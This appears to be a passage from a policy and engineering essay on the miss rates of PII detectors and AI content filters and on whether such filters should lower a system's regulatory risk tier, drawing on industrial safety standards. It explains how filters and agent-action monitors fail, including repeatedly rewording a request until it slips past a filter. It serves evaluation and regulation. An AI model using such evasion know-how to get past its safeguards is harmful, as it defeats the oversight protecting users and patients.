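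## What a filter's failure rate means across a whole deployment

Neither the laws nor the company policies that give credit for safeguards set a maximum miss rate. A hospital that wants such credit therefore has to work out what a given rate would mean for its own patients. Suppose it sends 10,000 letters a year, and the notes behind each letter contain eight identifiers. (Both numbers are assumed, for the arithmetic.)

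### From missed identifiers to leaking letters

As in the HIPAA calculation, a detector with recall r catches all n identifiers in a set of notes with probability rⁿ if its misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

P(at least one miss) = 1 − rⁿ

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* puts the recall of the best clinical tools at around 0.97 to 0.99. With a recall of 0.99 and eight identifiers per letter, the formula gives 7.7%, so about 770 of the 10,000 letters would reach the model with at least one identifier still in them. With a recall of 0.97, it gives 21.6%, or about 2,160 letters.

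By the same formula, the hospital would need a recall of 0.99^(1/8), or 99.87%, to keep leaks to 1% of its letters (100 a year).

A filter is more likely to miss a personal detail in a longer document. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested an open detector, GLiNER Guard, on synthetic British text. The detector left at least one personal detail fully visible in 4% of passages with about three such details each, but in 58% of full documents with about 26 each. Part of that increase is because the documents had more details to miss. The detector also did worse on the documents, where its recall on names, addresses and organisations was 88.9% instead of 98.7%. Beskorovainyi's own tool left a detail fully visible in only 0.2% of the documents, but he had developed the tool using the same generator that produced them.

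### Why real misses cluster

When misses are concentrated in difficult documents, the formula overstates how many documents leak. GLiNER Guard leaked PII in 38% of Beskorovainyi's clean documents and in 86% of the documents with typos, odd spacing or unusual number formats.

Real patient reports show a similar pattern. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) tested a name detector on reports of suspected side effects sent to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. The 71 reports that contained names had 179 name parts, including initials. The detector missed 24 of these, all in 13 reports. If the misses had been independent and every report had contained the average number of name parts, about 22 reports would have leaked at least one name part.

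With a recall of 0.99, the hospital's detector misses about 800 of 80,000 identifiers a year, whether or not the misses are clustered. If they come in groups of four, only 200 letters are affected, but each letter might reveal a name, a birth date, an address and a phone number together.

More documents can also leak than the formula predicts if the detector is bad at particular types of identifier. Krčo and colleagues tested this with texts that contained either one or five direct identifiers. The worst tool, which swaps words for similar ones, missed 33% of the single identifiers. From that rate, the formula predicts that 1 − 0.67⁵, or 86.5%, of the texts with five would leak, but 94% did. One likely reason is that the researchers used only six types of identifier, so nearly every text with five contained the types that this tool handles worst. Patient notes have the same problem if most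 of them contain a name, a birth date and a patient number. Because the formula's prediction can be too high or too low, the hospital should also run a test and count how many letters leak.

### Rare harms and false alarms

A content filter has a different problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. (These numbers are assumed too.) Over a million requests, the results would be:

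| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, a precision of about 1%, because the 1% of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged far outnumber all the harmful ones. Even with the 0.05% false-positive rate that Anthropic achieved on live traffic, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

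The Yellow Card test shows the same effect in real data. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the ordinary words, but 45% of its flags were wrong because the reports contained so few names. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that developers of deepfake detectors report precision at a stated base rate (the share of all cases that are actually harmful). An assessor could ask the developer of a content filter to do the same.

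Low precision makes human review expensive and less reliable. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, the hospital pays for about 336 hours of work to find 95 harmful requests. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm too. Reviewers never see the five harmful requests that the filter misses, and if they wrongly dismiss one in five of the 95 it flags, the hospital stops only 76 of the 100. Recall falls from 95% for the filter alone to 76% for the whole process.

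A second filter could check the alarms before a person does. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, reviewers would see about 590 alarms, of which 90 would be real. The two filters together would miss about five more requests than the first filter alone.

### Adding a second filter

More often, an owner adds a second filter to catch what the first one missed. The chance that something gets past both is

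P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each filter misses 5% of identifiers and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose the second filter misses 60% of the identifiers the first one missed, because those are hard for both. Together they then miss 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. Of the hospital's 80,000 identifiers, 2,400 would get through instead of 200. The second filter still helps, but multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate the leaks by a factor of twelve.

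Two passes of a filter are not necessarily independent, so the second can miss a much larger share of identifiers than the first. In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, Berzi, Berényi and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on hospital records containing 12,472 identifiers, and it missed 147 (1.2%). They then ran the same detector on the remaining text. At the same miss rate, about two of the 147 would have survived, but 41 did (28%). Most of the 41 were fragments, such as a forename on its own.

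Filters that work differently are more likely to miss different things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check what AI agents are about to do. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those models, almost exactly what independence predicts.

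Rules don't always make a good second layer, though. When Meldau and colleagues added hand-written rules to their detector, recall rose from 87% to 88% but precision fell from 55% to 26%. Using a different supplier for the second filter doesn't guarantee that it will catch what the first misses, either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. The only way to know how much a second filter adds is to run both on the same labelled text and count what both miss.

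### How many identifiers a test needs

Suppose the hospital tests its detector and finds no misses at all. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a detector that rarely misses can easily get through a short test. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that gives

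upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

The table shows what a perfect test result would still allow.

| Identifiers tested, with no misses | Miss rate could be as high as | Letters that could leak, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,160 |
| 300 | 1% | 770 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 |

To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the hospital therefore needs to test the filter on about 3,000 identifiers and find no misses. If it finds one miss, it needs about 4,700 identifiers.

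The identifiers in one letter aren't independent trials, since a badly typed letter can cause several misses. A more cautious method is to treat each letter as one trial. At eight identifiers each, 3,000 identifiers come from 375 letters, and 3/375 is 0.8%. That supports the same limit of 80 leaking letters, but it no longer proves that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of identifiers. The new tool missed none of the 12,636 numerical identifiers in 1,000 British documents, which would imply a recall of at least 99.97% if each identifier counted as a trial. Beskorovainyi used the more cautious method, treating each document as a trial, and claimed only 99.63% (at a slightly stricter confidence level).

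After fixing the detector's mistakes, the hospital also needs to test it on new letters. A perfect score on the old ones would show only that the fixes worked on those letters. Beskorovainyi generated seven sets of test documents in turn, because each set became development material once it revealed errors.

Gaps in the answer key also limit how low a miss rate a test can establish. Vats and colleagues had people audit 25 of their records and found that the key omitted fewer than 3.3% of the identifiers. That is a good key for comparing detectors, but if a key omits even 1% of the identifiers, a perfect score against it can't establish a miss rate of 0.1%.

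Sampling live traffic is a poor way to measure how often a filter misses rare harms. In the example with a million requests, the filter wrongly passed only five, so someone who read 10,000 of the passed requests would probably find none of the five. The hospital would have to test the filter with harmful requests it wrote itself, and those may differ from real ones.

### When real text stops resembling the test

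All these bounds assume that the test text is a random sample of what the filter will process. If a detector passes a test on 3,000 identifiers from typed English discharge summaries, that is weak evidence that it will work on scanned referrals or letters in Polish.

A filter's miss rate can vary greatly with language or document type. GLiNER Guard missed about 5% of the numerical identifiers in Beskorovainyi's British documents and 27% in the Russian ones. When Meldau and colleagues trained their detector only on hospital records, its recall on the Yellow Card reports was 66%. Adding such reports to the training data raised recall to 87%, and the whole gain came from short items such as initials.

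Scanning adds errors before the detector starts. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested redaction tools on 500 images of business documents. Amazon's text recognition software failed to read 14.6% of the names, contact details and reference numbers, so no detector that relied on its output could have found them. The best tools still left at least one such identifier on 96.8% of the pages, although the strict scoring counted a slightly misplaced mask as a miss.

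A small change in the mix of documents can sharply increase leaks while barely changing overall recall. Suppose the hospital's detector misses 1% of identifiers, and then a tenth of its letters start coming from a new clinic, where the detector misses 10%. Overall recall would fall only from 99% to 98.1%. But about 57% of the new clinic's letters would leak, and the hospital's total number of leaked letters would rise from about 770 a year to about 1,260.

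The filter can change without notice. Yang requested a particular language model as a filter, but the supplier used a different version for 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the field that records which model answered. A hospital that buys filtering as an online service should log that field and repeat its test when the version changes. It should also retest if it replaces the model that writes the letters, because a new model may word harmful drafts in ways the earlier test didn't cover.

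A filter's miss rate can also change as people adapt to it. If masking keeps spoiling letters, staff may start writing names as initials, which are harder to detect. Someone trying to get past a filter can also keep rewording a request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, so the average miss rate no longer applies to them.

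The hospital may not notice any of this from the filter's own statistics. A fall in the number of blocked drafts could mean fewer harmful drafts, or it could mean the filter is missing more of them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, makes the same point about the rates at which a filter allows and blocks requests. Estimating a filter's errors requires examples with known labels or samples that someone has judged independently.

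### How bad each miss is

A filter makes harm rarer but no milder, so the hospital also has to consider how much damage each miss does, and many do none. An expert reviewed the 13 Yellow Card reports that leaked and judged that one identified a person directly and two could do so when combined with other details. The other ten probably couldn't identify anyone. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* multiplies the chance of a leak by the chance that an attacker recognises it and the chance that the attacker can access the text. In a secure research environment where false names replace the detected ones, the last two chances may be close to zero, but these protections also only make harm rarer. The calculation also bases the chance of a leak on recall, which applies to a single identifier, and the chance of a leak somewhere in a whole letter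 is much higher.

Average recall is misleading when a filter's misses are mostly the most sensitive items. Suppose the hospital's notes contain 90 appointment dates and 10 HIV diagnoses, and that leaking a date would do 1 unit of harm while leaking a diagnosis would do 100. (The units are made up.) The table compares two detectors.

| | Dates missed, of 90 | Diagnoses missed, of 10 | Recall | Harm that remains |
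|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| Detector B | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 |

Detector A has better recall but leaves fifty times as much harm. Presidio showed a milder form of this pattern in REDACT, where it found 23% of the least sensitive details and 7% of the most sensitive. The language models did best on the most sensitive details.

To take severity into account, the hospital can estimate the remaining harm separately for each type of item and add up the results:

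remaining harm = sum over types of (number of items × miss rate × harm per miss)

The estimates of harm will be rough, but without them a large number of easy items can hide a few serious misses. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a detector that found 92% to 100% of the names, addresses and phone numbers in its evaluation set, but only 61% to 62% of the hospitals and early learning centres. Only 69 of the roughly 12,900 identifiers were hospitals or early learning centres, so those misses lowered overall recall by only about 0.2 percentage points. But in a report about a small child, the name of the early learning centre could be enough for a neighbour to identify the family.

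## How much credit a filter should earn

Once the hospital has estimated how much harm its filters fail to prevent, someone still has to decide whether the estimate should change the risk tier. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries make similar decisions about valves and alarms. They estimate how often an accident would happen without a safeguard, decide how much credit the safeguard deserves, and check whether the remaining frequency is acceptable. They have detailed rules about what can earn credit, and long experience with how people misapply those rules.

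### Safeguards as numbers

The usual measure is the risk reduction factor, the number by which a safeguard divides the frequency of a harmful event:

risk reduction factor = 1 / P(the safeguard fails when needed)

Suppose a petrol tank would overflow once every ten years without an automatic shut-off, and the shut-off fails one time in 100. With the shut-off, the tank should overflow 100 times less often, or about once in 1,000 years.

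Two international standards sort safeguards by this factor into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in process industries such as oil and chemicals. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes a SIL as a target probability of dangerous failure for one defined safety function. The table shows the bands that IEC (2003) set in IEC 61511 for safeguards that act only when something goes wrong. The last column converts the bands to recall, a calculation that is not part of the standard.

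| Level | Fails when needed | Risk reduction factor | Equivalent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

To earn a safety integrity level (SIL), a safeguard needs more than a good test result. Its owner also has to specify what it must do, design it to the standard, verify the design, and keep testing and maintaining it in use.

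The computer that runs a plant from day to day can also prevent accidents, for example by stopping a pump when a tank is full. But if its designers didn't follow either standard, the owner can only claim a factor of less than 10 for it, partly because a fault in this computer could cause the accident. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, point out that the limit holds even if a detailed calculation gives a better figure.

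### What makes a protection layer count

Engineers give full credit only to an "independent protection layer". AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from the American chemical engineers' institute, defines this as something that can stop an accident without being affected by whatever started it or by any other layer. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, quote four conditions from IEC 61511:

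- Specific: the layer prevents or limits one particular hazardous event.
- Independent: it shares no cause of failure with any other layer that gets credit.
- Dependable: its design deals with both random failures and systematic ones, such as a mistake in the specification.
- Auditable: the owner can check regularly that it still works.

The hospital's PII detector does well on the last condition. The hospital can run thousands of labelled notes through it in an afternoon, if the supplier allows it, whereas an engineer may have to interrupt production to test a valve. The detector is also specific, but only to leaked identifiers. The consultancy Primatech notes that the same safeguard can qualify for one accident scenario and not for another, so the detector would earn no credit for preventing a wrong dose.

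Credit also has to cover everything the layer needs in order to work. According to Chambers and Pearson, some British fuel companies claimed credit for an alarm but described only the sensor and the alarm itself, leaving out the person who had to respond and the valve that had to close. A content filter that alerts a reviewer likewise depends on the reviewer's response. In the earlier example, careless reviewing reduced the share of harmful requests stopped from 95% to 76%, which lowers the risk reduction factor from 20 to about 4.

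### Safety classes for medical software

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, allows something very close to a tier downgrade. In simplified form, software is class A if it can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause only non-serious injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. Higher classes require more documentation and testing. Manufacturers that don't classify their software must treat it as class C.

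*Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* explains that hardware or other mechanisms can lower the class if they reduce the risk of injury. Examples from Johner Institute, which advises device makers, include a motor that physically cannot turn faster than is safe, a second program on its own hardware that checks the first one's results and can intervene, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. Manufacturers have to verify that each control is in place and works, which for human checks usually requires usability tests.

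The control has to be outside the software system. A component that monitors another component of the same system can reduce the risk, but it can't lower the class. Manufacturers also have to assume, when they classify the software, that it will fail (with a probability of 1, in Johner Institute's account of the standard). Showing that the software rarely fails therefore doesn't lower its class. The developer has to show that something else would prevent the injury when the software fails.

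Until 2015, IEC 62304 allowed only hardware to justify a lower class, according to the *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells software-testing tools. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) then introduced a risk-based approach. A second edition of the standard is in preparation but may not appear until 2029.

If the provider sold the hospital's assistant as a tool for choosing insulin doses, the assistant would be a medical device. It would start in class C because a wrong dose could kill. A content filter built into the assistant wouldn't lower its class, but a separate program that compared every dose with the patient's notes might, and so might a doctor who checked each dose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, however, the doctor's check wouldn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk.

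### A factor of 20, on paper

A filter with 95% recall misses 1 harmful item in 20, so its risk reduction factor is 20, which by number alone would put it in the SIL 1 band. But few filter developers follow anything like IEC 61511, and if regulators treated filters like ordinary control systems, they would credit this one with less than half of that factor. Neither IEC standard was written for AI filters, so this is an analogy, but there are good reasons to be as cautious about filters as engineers are about control systems.

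The factor by which a filter reduces harmful output depends on which cases reach it. As a made-up example, suppose a content filter misses 1% of blatantly harmful drafts and 50% of subtly harmful ones. If 8% of the harmful drafts in a test are subtle, recall is about 95% and the factor is about 20. If 40% of the harmful drafts in real use are subtle, the same filter's recall falls to 79% and the factor to about 5. Unlike a physical hazard such as a rising petrol level, a person trying to get past the filter would deliberately seek the kind of draft it misses.

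The model behind the filter can cause a similar shift without any attacker. Developers train language models to refuse blatant requests, so an output filter may rarely see blatantly harmful drafts. If all the harmful drafts it sees are subtle, the filter in this example has a factor of only 2.

Software can also repeat the same failure every time. A valve that sticks once because of wear may close properly next time, but a detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it in every letter about that patient. If a detector always finds the names of 95 patients and never finds those of another five, it reduces the number of exposed patients by a factor of 20, but those five get no protection, and running it again wouldn't help them.

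Engineers are cautious about this kind of failure. IEC acknowledges that many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that no broadly accepted way exists to validate software reliability statistically, which is why software safety standards rely heavily on the development process. Filters are easier to measure than most safety software because they make so many separate decisions, but the measurements are reliable only to the extent that the test text resembles the text the filter processes in use.

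The filter and the model may also miss the same errors. IEC 61511 warns that one cause can disable both control equipment and the equipment meant to catch its failure if the two are similar. Likewise, if a language model checks another model's letters and both learned the same outdated advice about a drug, the checker may miss the error. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, therefore separates safeguards by mechanism, model and organisation.

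People make the same mistake with human checks. One fuel company assumed that an operator would misread a tank's level once in 1,000 times, that a colleague checking the reading would err just as often, and that both would be wrong only once in a million times. Chambers and Pearson objected that two people who work together aren't independent, and that even the 1 in 1,000 figure was optimistic.

Finally, even a correct factor of 20 doesn't show how many failures remain. IEC 61511 rates safeguards that work continuously by dangerous failures per hour, and the weakest band allows at most one every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At 95% recall on 80,000 identifiers a year, the hospital's detector would miss about one every two hours. Most missed identifiers do far less harm than a petrol explosion, so the hospital doesn't need to meet the industrial limit, but it does need to consider the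 number of misses as well as the factor.

### The case for credit

The main argument for giving filters credit is that duties should be proportionate to risk. If two hospitals use the same assistant and one has made leaks much rarer, it seems wasteful to impose the same privacy duties on both. The AI risk score *CORTEX* reflects this view by counting residual risk, and IEC 62304 applies the same view to medical software.

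Johner Institute advises manufacturers against matching documentation to risk, though it accepts that the idea looks attractive. It argues that a lower class makes undetected software errors more likely, that developers struggle to work to different specifications within one system, and that arguing about the class can take more time than the lower class saves. It recommends developing all such software professionally, which in its view meets the class C requirements anyway. This argument is strong for documentation that a good developer would write anyway, but weaker for duties such as outside assessments, which cost money however well the developer works. More generally, the lower tier may remove the testing and monitoring that would show whether the filter still deserves its credit.

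Credit can also encourage owners to install safeguards. An owner who gains nothing from a good filter may buy a cheap one or none. This argument supports credit based on how well a filter performs, but not credit for having any filter. Regulators could simply require owners to have a filter, and rewarding them for having one encourages them to buy the cheapest that qualifies.

The fuel industry offers some evidence that calculating how well safeguards work can lead to better ones. After a tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and exploded in December 2005, operators of similar sites had to calculate how well their tanks were protected. Chambers and colleagues looked at 15 of these studies. They found serious faults in the calculations, but 11 studies recommended a new or better system to prevent overfilling, and only three concluded that the existing protection was enough. However,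 these operators were under close scrutiny after a disaster, and a software company seeking a lower tier might be less willing to find a gap.

### The case against credit

Opponents can cite the same studies as a warning about self-reported figures. All 15 took data from the standard's tables without enough justification, and many failed to show that their protection layers were independent. Only one tested how far its conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption. Chambers and Pearson report that one engineer didn't know where his company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them. Gasiola and colleagues' warning about "risk hacking" suggests that owners of AI systems would have similar problems, with a stronger motive.

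Small choices can change the factor a lot. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which proposes safety layers for AI agents, gives one layer a 95% chance of working and cites a tool with 90.1% recall in support. The factor is 20 at 95% but about 10 at 90.1%, though the paper presents its numbers as illustrative and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Errors in an answer key matter even more. When Palacios and colleagues corrected the answer key for ten difficult notes, the detector's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.847, which would cut its factor from about 36 to 6.5.

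The obvious reply is to have someone else do the measuring. Chambers and colleagues also wanted to keep the method, and they called for better training, guidance and data.

A safeguard can also deteriorate after it has earned credit. At Buncefield, the tank had a separate switch to stop an overflow, which needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position. The *Buncefield report* found that nobody fitted the padlock because the supplier hadn't told the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator that it was needed. On paper, the tank still had two forms of overfill protection. A software update that changes a filter's settings unnoticed could have the same effect. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* notes that companies often don't consider how to audit a protection layer until someone has to.

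Supporters of giving filters credit can answer that this is a reason to monitor filters rather than ignore them when assigning a tier. That is reasonable if the regulator has enough staff to act on what the monitoring finds. Otherwise, a tier that doesn't need rechecking is safer.

The hardest objection to answer is that some harms are outside what the filter checks. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes checks for AI agents that manage computer infrastructure, gives the example of a command to delete database records that is unsafe only because a backup has failed. A guardrail trained to recognise harmful content may not flag it. It may also miss the hospital's wrong dose and the bank's unfair ranking. A rule could answer the objection by giving credit for each harm separately, but a tier is a single label for the whole system, so credit for one harm will often leave the label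 unchanged.

### Four possible rules

A lawmaker or an organisation writing its own scheme could treat filters in at least four ways. The table shows what each would mean for the bank's ranking tool and the hospital's assistant.

| Rule | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | Same tier | Same tier |
| Credit for having a filter | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Credit for measured performance | Same tier | Probably the same tier |
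| Same tier, some duties relaxed | Lighter duties for stored CVs at most | Lighter privacy duties, if tests support them |

Giving filters no credit is simple and hard to manipulate, and it produces the right result for the bank, whose tool still ranks people after names are removed. It is less satisfactory for the hospital, because a hospital that spends heavily on masking would have the same duties as one that does none, unless the tier itself requires masking.

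A rule that rewards an owner for having a filter gets both cases wrong. The bank would leave the high-risk tier even though its tool could still mark down the member of a women's football club. The hospital would move to a lower tier even if its detector missed a third of the names. Canada's questionnaire partly avoids this problem by requiring most of the mitigation points before it reduces the score, but its question about de-identification has the same weakness.

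If credit depended on measured performance, the bank would have to show that masking removes the harm that put recruitment on the list. It couldn't show this even if its filter caught every name. The hospital has a better case under Liu and colleagues' scheme, because only the sensitivity of its data keeps the assistant in the top tier. But its filter would probably fail a serious re-identification test, because the details the model needs to write a useful letter are enough to identify Olivia Hart.

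The remaining option keeps the system in its tier and relaxes only the duties related to the filtered harm. US medical regulation already separates duties in a similar way. According to Johner Institute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers set a documentation level for each function of a product, whereas IEC 62304 classifies software systems or components. The FDA levels determine which documents a manufacturer must submit, not which it must write. A regulator of AI systems could likewise let the hospital file fewer privacy reports while still requiring it to test its detector and keep the results.

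This rule would reward the hospital for good masking without relaxing the clinical checks on its letters. The bank might get simpler rules for storing masked CVs, but it would still have to test for bias and keep people involved in hiring. But the rule is complex, because the regulator has to decide which duties each kind of filter affects, and owners would gain less than they would from a lower tier. It still fits both examples best, because it doesn't require one number to represent several different harms.

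### What a performance-based rule would need

A lawmaker might still want a filter's measured performance to lower a system's tier, or to decide which duties to relax. Either rule would need conditions. The seven proposed below are based partly on the industrial standards and partly on the evidence about filters. They are not an existing legal test.

A filter should earn credit only for the harm it addresses. The highest remaining risk would then set the tier, much as FIPS 199 and its companion standard use the highest of three ratings. Even excellent masking couldn't lower the tier if the assistant still posed a high risk of wrong treatment.

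The factor should come from a cautious estimate of recall, not from the test result. A detector that misses 5 of 100 identifiers has a measured recall of 95%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10.2%, so the hospital should get a factor of 9.8 instead of 20. With 50 misses in 1,000, that upper limit is 6.3% and the factor is about 16. Both limits have 95% confidence and assume independent misses. This approach would give owners who want more credit a reason to run larger tests.

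Someone independent of the owner and the vendor should run those tests on text from the actual deployment. British guidance for fuel sites, which Chambers and Pearson quote, says that data from the operation under review is preferable and warns that manufacturers may have obtained their figures in "an idealised environment". So a hospital in Leeds should not rely on a filter's score on nursing notes from Boston. The tester also needs to check the answer key for omissions.

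A PII detector should also have to pass a re-identification test, such as the motivated intruder test, extended to include intruders who know the patients. In Krčo and colleagues' test on standard text, Presidio cut the share of people identified from 100% to 41%, a factor of only about 2.4, although the researchers had chosen people who were easy to single out.

Credit should be capped, and a factor of 10 is a sensible starting point because engineers already use it for systems that don't meet their safety standards. The cap would undervalue some filters. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a factor of nearly 20. A rule could allow more than 10 for filters with that kind of development and adversarial testing, as IEC 61511 does for control systems built to its requirements. The rule should also limit how often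 an owner can claim credit for related filters. The consultancy Kenexis describes a comparable limit on claims for a plant's control system in any one accident scenario.

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the owner keeps the credit. The hospital could regularly add invented notes with known identifiers to its traffic and count how many the detector misses. It should also repeat the full test after any significant change.

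The owner should lose the credit when the filter no longer performs well enough. Under IEC 61511, a company that finds a dangerous fault in a safeguard with no backup must put the process in a safe state or repair the safeguard within a set time, and provide equally effective protection in the meantime. For the hospital, following this model could mean having staff check every masked note until the detector passes a new test. If staff couldn't keep up, the hospital would have to stop using the assistant or accept the duties of the higher tier.

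However, automatic loss of credit could discourage owners from looking for faults. A rule could reduce this effect by suspending credit briefly when an owner reports and fixes a fault, and for much longer when someone else discovers one the owner had hidden.
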